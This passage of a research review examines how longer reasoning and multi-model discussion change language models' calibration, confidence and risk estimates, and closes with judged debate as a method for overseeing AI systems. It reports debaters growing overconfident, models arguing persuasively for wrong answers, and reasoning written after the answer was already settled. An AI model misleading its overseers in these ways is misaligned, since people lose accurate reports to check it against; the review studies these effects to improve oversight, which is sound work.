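Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, but their figures support a narrower claim. The increases in the table end at 384 and 320 tokens, a tiny fraction of the largest budget. Accuracy on the climate statements rose to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and had returned to its starting level by the largest budget. The early gain was only ten statements out of 300. A limit of a few hundred tokens may also interrupt a model in the middle of an argument, which is a different problem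 from letting it think for too long.

Web search made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45.0%, its best result without search, to 88.3%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models lack the right evidence more than they lack reasoning ability. However, the IPCC's reports are online and print each label at the end of its statement, so a search could have found the exact statement with its label. The study's limitations section discusses IPCC text in the models' training data but not this possibility. The result is therefore weak evidence about risks for which nobody has published an answer.

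### Confidence when the answers stop improving

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured models' confidence in their own answers. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. More reasoning improved calibration where it improved the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

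They also examined the questions that models got wrong at every effort level. Because none of the answers was right, the calibration error on these questions equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Models also grow more confident in debates, but evidently this can happen without an opponent.

This result looks worse than it would in ordinary use because the sample includes only failures and so excludes any questions on which greater confidence was justified. But a risk panel usually can't tell which kind of question it has, so it shouldn't treat a model's rising confidence as a sign that it is getting closer to the truth.

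Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked how confident it was in the original answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking the copy to look for flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest why long reasoning might cause overconfidence. In their account, the first few words commit the model to an answer, later text mostly supports that answer, and the model's confidence rises as the support accumulates. This resembles the error of counting one argument several times. They predict that calibration error will first fall and then rise as the reasoning budget grows.

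Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment doesn't support this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 47 trick questions and prompted it for four different amounts of reasoning. Overconfidence roughly halved, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 49 points with no reasoning and by about 25 points with the most. Yet they report calibration errors of only 1 to 10 points. These figures can't be right, because calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy regardless of sign, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. Only 42% of the replies in the study were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that models may have given usable replies more often when their confidence was high.

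### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model was right 72% of the time and had a calibration error of 12.9 points, while a reasoning model built on the same base was right 73% of the time and had an error of 4.2 points.

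Yoon and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they reasoned longer, while that of the ordinary models showed no consistent trend or got worse. In one example, a model's confidence rose when it checked its answer, fell when it generated an alternative, and rose again when it rejected it.

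To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and changes of direction from one model's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points, about the same as with no reasoning (15.0). Making models continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration. They therefore attribute the benefit to the quality of the reasoning rather than its quantity.

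The studies disagree partly because reasoning can improve calibration when it gives a model a reason to doubt its first answer, but not when it only defends that answer. Reasoning also doesn't fully fix calibration, since the reasoning models still rarely stated confidence below 55%, even on questions they often got wrong. Results also vary by model. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, including some questions that had no answer. Thinking made one model decline the unanswerable questions 4 to 13 percentage points more often and another decline them less often. Reducing a third model's thinking budget made almost no difference.

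### More reasoning and more evidence

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in forecasting performance at higher effort. It replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day while models forecast 330 events, and it tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5, released in 2026, at five effort levels. The model's accuracy and probability scores improved up to the second-highest level, and the highest level brought no further gain in accuracy. But the model also used its tools, including news search, much more at high effort, so the improvement may have come from the extra evidence.

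Other comparisons kept GPT 5.5 at its highest effort and varied the evidence. When the researchers stopped adding news after the first day, the model's final forecasts were right 17.9% of the time, compared with 24.8% when new articles arrived daily. In a separate test, the model was right about twice as often when it could search freely as when it received only the results of a single search. Searching freely also requires reasoning, because the model has to decide what to look for next. Unlike in the IPCC test, these searches couldn't return the answer, because the events hadn't happened yet.

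The method a model uses to turn evidence into a probability also matters. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary search agent with a structured version on questions from prediction markets. The structured version calculates a starting probability from data where it can, then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each additional factor. It merges or discards factors that share a cause before multiplying, which helps prevent double counting. On Polymarket questions, the small GPT-5.4-mini had a Brier score of 0.127 with the structured version, slightly better than the larger GPT-5.4's 0.134 with the ordinary agent.

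### When a model only rehearses its first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how eight reasoning models solved maths problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. The text after the first such point used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the later passages kept the same answer, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also rechecked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking was more useful.

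A model may settle on an answer before writing it down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA, its predictions improved gradually along with the text, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

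In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe of the models' internal activity to predict many answers before the models had written any reasoning. Altering the activity that the probe relied on often changed the answer, so that activity was at least partly a cause. But a prediction can succeed because one answer is already the most likely, and the title of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) implies that an answer that can be read early shouldn't be treated as a final choice.

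Forecasting models can also rely too heavily on their earlier work. Goel and colleagues found that models sometimes treated explanations in their saved notes as facts and then made overconfident mistakes. In another test, the researchers gave five models the weakest model's forecasts as a starting point. After three months of news and feedback that the forecasts were scoring badly, none of the models had improved them enough to match the score for making no forecast.

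GPT 5.5 was more accurate when it forecast each event from scratch on the day before the outcome was due (31.2% correct) than when it updated its forecasts throughout the three months (24.8% correct), although it had access to the same news by the end of that period. In the from-scratch runs, the model also handled only one question at a time, so anchoring on old forecasts may explain only part of the difference.

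## Experiments on models that discuss with one another

A model confident in a wrong answer may drop it when another model objects, or keep it because another model agrees. Some researchers studying such discussions recorded debaters' confidence, some scored forecasts, and others tracked opinions on policy or accuracy on exam questions. The one study here that asked models to estimate risks from AI did not have them discuss their estimates.

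### Confidence in winning a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue for or against six policy motions adapted from school debating championships. Each debate had three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, the two models wrote at the same time, so neither had seen the other's speech for that round. After each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

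The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek Chat and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four settings.

| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
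| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, with stated chances visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Confidence rose in every setting. Averaged over the four settings, each model's confidence rose by 4 to 16 points. The rise after the rebuttal in the third setting was too small to distinguish from chance.

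One side wins each debate, so over many debates the average stated chance of winning should be 50% in every round. This check doesn't require knowing who won, which is useful because the AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves. When debaters faced a different model, their average stated chance was 23 points too high after the opening and 33 points too high by the end. A coherent debater's estimate would rise this much after it saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.85 in its own favour, but both debaters can't have received such evidence on average.

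In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong, because each debater had seen its own closing speech but not its opponent's, and both could occasionally have good reason to think they were ahead. Prasad and Nguyen also argue that hearing an opponent should moderate confidence, but a debater who is clearly winning should become more confident. The evidence of error is the two sides' average confidence, because if their estimates were coherent, the loser's confidence would fall as much as the winner's rose.

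The stated chances were also bets, and the betting rules did not reward debaters for stating their true confidence. A winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser lost its bet. If the winner's own bet was simply returned, a larger bet added risk without increasing the possible gain, so the best bet was zero. If the winner gained both amounts, any debater with a better than even chance should have bet everything. One model wrote in its private notes that it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". But strategy probably explains little of the overall rise, because another model compared the bets with the private notes and judged that 94% of bets in debates between different models matched the confidence in the notes.

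Prompts changed the result more. When Prasad and Nguyen told copies of one model to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might, confidence rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. When they told the copies that the opponent was highly skilled, it rose by 6.7 points. The models had been assigned a side to defend, and they seem to have given their own arguments more weight than their opponent's unless a prompt told them to consider both.

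Prasad and Nguyen also ran 28 debates that added a second rebuttal as a fourth round. Only five models kept to the required format reliably enough: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and QwQ-32B. Average confidence rose from 49.7% after the opening to 52.1% after the first rebuttal and 58.6% after the closing. Confidence rose from 54% to 73% for o3-mini and stayed fairly stable for Claude and Gemini, while QwQ's fell to 32% in the middle and finished at 58%.

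The total rise of 9 points is about the same as the 8.5 points that these five models averaged over three rounds in the main experiment, so the extra round had no obvious effect. But the two tests may not be comparable. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low starting point to the choice of models, yet the same five opened at an average of 72.7% in the main debates between different models. They opened near 50% only when the prompt gave them that figure. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the size of the effect may have changed since.

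As with human reviewers, growing confidence does not imply a higher risk estimate. Two debaters arguing over whether a system would cause a harm might each treat their estimated chance of winning as their chance of being right. If that chance rose from 73% to 83% for both, their mean risk estimate would stay at 50%, but the gap between their estimates would widen from 46 to 66 percentage points. A review that used only one debater's estimates would show the risk clearly rising or falling, depending on which side that debater had been told to argue.

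### Forecasts before and after an exchange

Forecasting panels resemble a risk review more closely, because the models give probabilities and do not argue for a side. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them and gave an updated forecast. The panel's forecast was the median.

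Some panels combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of these models. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. In some panels they gave every model all three, and in others they gave each model a different one. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better.

| Panel | Background information | Before exchange | After exchange |
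|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without adjusting for their number, and the simplest adjustment, multiplying the p-value by four, would raise it to 0.068. The improvement is also small, roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8% on a typical question.

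Using different models improved scores about as much as letting them talk. Before any exchange, the mixed panels with shared information scored 0.024 better than the panels of copies, and the exchange improved their scores by another 0.020. Copies gained nothing from the exchange, as the martingale model of debate would predict, though that model describes exchanges of answers without reasons. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies make the same errors, so reading another copy's forecast provides no independent view.

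The experiment was a weak test of whether discussion helps models pool what they know. Background information did not significantly improve forecasts before the discussion, so the panels whose members each had part of it had little of value to share. The information may have been poor, since another model had condensed it from comments on the Metaculus site.

Schneider and Schramm compared calibration by looking at plots and saw no consistent change. With 202 questions spread over ten bands of probability, each band would hold about 20, and the observed frequency in a band could easily be 10 points off by chance, so a modest change in calibration would not show up. They also don't report whether forecasts tended to rise or fall. A better log loss means forecasts moved toward the outcomes, which could happen with no average shift up or down.

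In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied how they divided a fixed set of evidence among the models and how many times the models exchanged forecasts. Their system, InfoDelphi, uses three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, and they tested it on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with up to 30 documents collected in advance. All three copies read the most relevant half, and the system divided the remaining documents among them, so each copy had documents the others hadn't seen.

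| Exchanges of forecasts and reasons | Brier score (lower is better) | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| One | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Two | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Li and colleagues think one exchange is enough for the copies to share most of their private evidence, and that a second mainly moves them toward consensus. Their explanation resembles the persuasive-arguments account of human discussion, in which talking has less effect as people run out of new arguments.

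The worsening after the second exchange is less certain than it looks in the table. When Li and colleagues ran the one-exchange version three times with the same model, the Brier score averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009). The 0.178 therefore came from a better-than-average run, and the 0.196 after two exchanges is within the normal variation of a one-exchange panel. The evidence that the first exchange helps is stronger, because scores improved on average for all three models they tried. The average for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.184 to 0.163, though the average for the weaker Llama 4 Scout fell only from 0.209 to 0.204.

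Exchanging reasons helped the copies more than exchanging numbers. When they exchanged forecasts without explanations, the score was 0.211, no better than with no exchange. A colleague's number can still add information about the outcome, because it depends on evidence the recipient hasn't seen. Li and colleagues overlook this when they claim to show mathematically that exchanging only numbers can never add such information. The copies may have failed to benefit because a number alone doesn't show whether the evidence behind it is separate, as with the two reviewers at 25% in the earlier example.

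The study also found that the first exchange removed 90–92% of the variance between the copies' forecasts when they all read the same documents, and 73% when the private documents were allocated by relevance. Copies of a model are therefore likely to agree after one exchange, whether or not they have found the right answer.

InfoDelphi gives more weight to forecasts further from 50%, on the theory that a model with strong evidence will make a more extreme forecast. This worked on Polymarket questions, where extreme forecasts were usually right. It would be dangerous in a review of rare harms, because when every estimate is below 50%, the lowest gets the most weight. For the three reviewers from the earlier example, who estimated 5%, 10% and 30%, this weighting would produce a pooled estimate of about 8.5%, compared with a median of 10% and a mean of 15%.

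### Estimates of a risk from AI

The five simulated personas in the ransomware study estimated the kind of quantity an oversight panel needs. They answered only once, so the study can't measure the effect of deliberation length, but their answers show what a panel of models might look like before discussion begins.

Murray and colleagues found that the personas' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. The personas' estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The risk model multiplies these factors, so the differences compound. If two factors are each 70% lower, the product is 9% of the human figure.

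The personas' estimates also varied less than the humans' did. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among personas that were all descriptions given to the same model. The second explanation seems likely, because Lorenz and Fritz found much larger differences between models than between personas. If the panel had been set to stop once its members agreed, it might have stopped immediately, with an estimate far below the human one.

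A model's plausible range can affect expected harm even if its best guess is right. Murray and colleagues represented quantities such as damage with a distribution whose mean is (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6. Suppose an estimator's best guess is $1 million of damage, with a range from $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is about $2.4 million. If the estimator lowers only the highest value, to $2 million, the mean falls to about $1.1 million.

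In two of the nine attack scenarios, the models' estimates implied that current AI reduced the total risk. The models lowered several factors slightly on the grounds that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and these small decreases multiplied into a large one. They had also often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the expected harm further. Discussion could also lower expected harm if reviewers become surer of their best guesses and trim the upper ends of their ranges. A record of best guesses alone would show no upward or downward shift.

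The personas were less consistent than the humans in one respect. The prompts asked about AI systems that could solve progressively harder hacking tasks, so the estimated risk should never have fallen from one task to the next. The human panel's total rose steadily, but the personas' total sometimes fell. The humans saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them keep their answers in order.

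### Opinions, polarization and a control without discussion

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to recreate the French experiment on group polarization. Four simulated participants started with opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 (a mean of +1.5) on a scale from −3 to +3. They discussed a question until they agreed and then gave private ratings again. If they had polarized as the French students did, the mean would have risen.

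The models' mean rating moved by −0.09 points on average over 24 runs, eight with each of three models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.56, so the average is uncertain by roughly plus or minus a quarter of a point. It is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but probably below the shifts of 0.28 and 0.48 points that French students showed on the same scale. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final mean was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the models mostly reached agreement by compromise. Human groups behaved similarly when they had to agree without talking, but became more extreme when they talked.

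The results depended somewhat on wording, which the average does not show. One way of describing the participants produced a mean shift of −0.44. In an earlier set of 12 runs with the same starting opinions, the groups' agreed positions moved 0.58 points toward the middle. A panel of models could therefore drift because of a sentence in its instructions, and people who always gave it the same instructions might never notice.

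Liu and colleagues then tested five sentences, adding each one separately to the participants' instructions, to see which would cause polarization. One told participants that they would rather say what they think than settle in the middle. Discussions became two and a half times as long, but ratings stayed near the same middle. This is one of the few interventions that greatly lengthened discussion of a fixed question. The result counts against the idea that more talk by itself pushes models to extremes, although it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the sentence also told participants to resist compromise. Only a sentence about not wanting to hold up the group had a clear effect on ratings, lowering the mean by a further 0.23 points.

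*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026) describes a much longer test, in which ten copies of a model discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. Each copy had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric vehicles are practical. In every round, each copy wrote a statement, read the others' statements and answered six survey questions. The researchers combined its answers into a score from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour).

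The study's most useful feature is a control in which the same personas answered the same survey 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but had no discussion. The standard deviation of opinions began at 0.47 in every group, and the table shows its final value in each.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
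| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Opinions converged in every group that held a discussion, but for five of the six models the spread also fell without one. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose personas grew further apart without discussion. Discussion made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, and it kept Claude Sonnet 5's opinions further apart than they were without it. Without this control, discussion would have appeared to cause convergence that came partly or wholly from answering the same questions again.

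The control removed both the task of writing a statement and the statements of others, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hearing from peers. Each result also comes from only a few runs. Still, the control shows why a change in a panel's estimates after discussion can't be assumed to be an effect of the discussion. The experts in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk had no such control group.

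When the researchers gave the personas strong convictions, five for subsidies and five against, the models differed even more. Without discussion, every persona in the five models tested stayed on its own side for 20 rounds. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 personas did, and their average shift from their starting position was 0.51 points, compared with 0.26 without discussion. All the GPT-4.1 personas stayed on their own side, and those in favour of subsidies became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91. A company that wants a sceptic on its panel can't assume that a model instructed to be sceptical will remain so.

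In another test, all the personas started at exactly zero, and none of the groups split into opposing camps. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that the models can maintain or amplify a division but do not create one. Group polarization, as social psychologists define it, exaggerates a group's initial lean. The groups that started at zero had no lean, and neither did the main panel, whose opinions were evenly spaced on both sides. These groups are more like the evenly split student groups whose halves moved closer together.

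The researchers report spread and individual movement but not the signed shift of the group's mean, though one of their fitted models suggests a direction. In four of five runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best description was a steady drift of all opinions from a mean of zero toward one point, which they estimate at −0.29, on the side against subsidies. Such a drift depends on the language model's own tendencies and would push every panel built on that model the same way, whatever its members first thought.

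### Accuracy over successive rounds

Most experiments on multi-agent debate record only whether the final answer is right. One exchange often improves accuracy. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of small models whether behaviour in 2,600 short stories fitted the etiquette of the country where each was set. Each model answered, criticised the other's answer and then answered again. In 19 of 21 pairs, both models became more accurate than they were alone. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided.

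Part of the benefit of debate came from taking a second look at the answer. When a single model criticised its own answer, its accuracy improved by about 3% on average, compared with about 7% after debate. Debate improved both models more than self-criticism did in only 9 of the 21 pairs. The larger model scored 79.2% when it answered the questions by itself, and only two pairs matched that score, even with its help. For someone with access to a better model, asking it directly would usually have been more accurate and cheaper.

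Further rounds have been less useful. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy between the second and fifth rounds. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematical questions with pictures. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as rounds were added, and on the competition problems it fell slightly after the first few rounds. They used 500 questions from each set, so differences of a point or two could be chance. This result is better evidence that extra rounds bring no large gain than that they reduce accuracy.

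Debate as a whole was little better than voting in the same study. On seven sets of text questions, standard debate, with three models and two rounds, beat a majority vote among five independent answers by an average of at most 1.3 points for any of the five models tested, and did slightly worse for one. A version in which one model had to play devil's advocate did much worse. It lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 51.0% for a single answer to 38.2%. An assigned opponent may keep a discussion going after the useful objections have run out, and a weak model has trouble telling which objections are useful.

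To find out why debates fail, the researchers read 100 that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, often reaching a wrong consensus. In another 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not selected as the final answer. More rounds would probably not help in the first kind of case. In the second, a record of every answer from every round would at least have shown that the panel had considered the right one.

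A third experiment found a slightly later plateau. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) had models speak one after another, each having read everything said so far. In a pilot, agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth round, and the main experiment used four rounds. Each panel had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. There were ten such combinations, and the panels answered about 800 multiple-choice questions.

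When the stronger model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the panel was more accurate. Only the first speaker's first answer was independent of the others, so a wrong answer from a weaker model could shape the discussion before the stronger model answered. Four rounds of discussion did not remove the disadvantage of speaking last, but instructions that made the stronger model less agreeable partly corrected it. A panel can avoid the problem more simply by collecting everyone's estimate before anyone speaks, as the IDEA protocol does with human experts.

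The plateau is not universal. *When Debate Helps* found that Qwen3-4B kept improving relative to a vote as rounds were added, and newer or larger models may make better use of a long discussion. But all these tests used questions on which a model can sometimes recognise a correct answer, so they provide, if anything, an upper limit on how much extra rounds could improve an estimate that no one can check.

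### Which quantities change with length

Of the effects of longer discussion, growth in confidence has the clearest evidence for its direction. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, confidence rose in both later rounds and in all four settings, even though the average could only be wrong. The finding applies to models defending an assigned side, and prompting them to consider the other side removed most of the increase.

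Models usually converge more with discussion, but most of the convergence can happen in a single exchange, and much of it would happen if the models just answered again. Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception, whose personas converged less when they talked.

There is too little evidence to say whether discussion improves or worsens calibration. A single exchange between models slightly improved forecasts when the models differed or had different evidence. However, overall forecast scores also reflect how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, so the improvement may not be in calibration. None of the experiments tracked calibration over many rounds. Only one test gave a group of models a clear initial lean, and that group did not polarize, even in longer discussions.

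The signed shift matters most to a panel with a release limit, but these experiments show no general direction. Gemini 3.7 Flash drifted against subsidies, and the debating models in *Completing Missing Annotation* drifted toward "irrelevant", so the direction may depend on the model and the question. Schneider and Schramm have published their data, which include 2,424 individual forecasts from before the exchange and the same number from after it. Anyone could use them to calculate whether forecasts of unlikely events tended to rise or fall.

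## Debates and conversations in which a judge hears models argue

Models that discuss a question among themselves can all settle on the same wrong answer. In judged debate, a person or a weaker model outside the discussion makes the decision. A longer debate could expose more mistakes for the judge, but it could also be harder to follow. In most experiments that changed only the number of rounds, extra rounds made little difference to judges' accuracy.

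### How a short debate can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two debaters each state an answer, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. Only one debater can win, so each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

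"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater answers the other's last point instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater who switches to a new suggestion, such as Hawaii, loses.

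A debate can be short because it follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, which branches at every reply. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the winner is the side that the whole tree supports. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can guess which of two professionals is stronger by watching who wins, without understanding their moves.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of those are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks a quarter, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some arithmetic and one check instead of a million checks.

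Irving and his co-authors use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to describe the general case. They model the judge as an algorithm H that can only do quick calculations. Without debaters, H can answer only questions that such calculations can solve. If Alice makes a statement x, H can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob can then reply with y, Alice wins on question q only if she has a statement that survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement lengthens this formula. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

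Length therefore has some value in theory, because a fixed cap on statements limits which questions a debate can settle. But according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE without reading the whole transcript. The number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling that length adds only a fixed amount of reading.

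These results assume perfect debaters, a judge who makes no mistake on the final step, and a final step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that their method of splitting a long simulation in half works only if the simulation involves no chance, and that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the debaters can't show the coin. Debates about the probability that criminals will misuse an AI system have the same problem, since no debater can show the judge what will happen. A debate could still settle parts of the estimate, such as whether a test report records a particular failure.

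"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The classifier was slightly more accurate after the longer debates, but every statement in them was a real pixel from the image and so could not be false.

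### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of debate with human writers and judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Writers who knew a long passage wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer, but the arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole passage. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

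In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that longer debates gave better results. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a question on it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In the consultancy sessions, an adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

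| Setting | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Information gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 bits |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 bits |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 bits |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 bits |

A gain of one bit means the judge's probability for the right answer doubled. Debates between people were the shortest and most accurate, but judges probably asked for more rounds when they were unsure, so this isn't evidence that short debates are better.

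The improvement over Parrish and colleagues' experiments isn't evidence for longer debates either, because the experiments differed in other ways. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story, so they depended on the debaters for evidence. They could also question the debaters, and they found out after each session whether they had been right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate has helped less when judges could see the passage, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

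In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found similar gains when the judge had no control over the debate's length. Language models debated questions from the same collection for exactly three rounds, and the judges couldn't see the stories.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
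| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges evidently don't need to choose the length of a debate to benefit from it.

### Experiments that changed the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after six rounds as after one. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, but the researchers used three in their main experiments so that debaters could criticise each other and respond.

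They infer that the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over the rounds. This could explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline, but flat accuracy doesn't imply it. One of their own measurements also suggests the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo rated candidate arguments for persuasiveness, it gave those for the wrong answer a lower chance of winning in later rounds.

A simpler explanation for the flat accuracy is that the later rounds contained little new evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that debaters often repeated quotations from earlier rounds. Michael and colleagues found that 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in their debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people.

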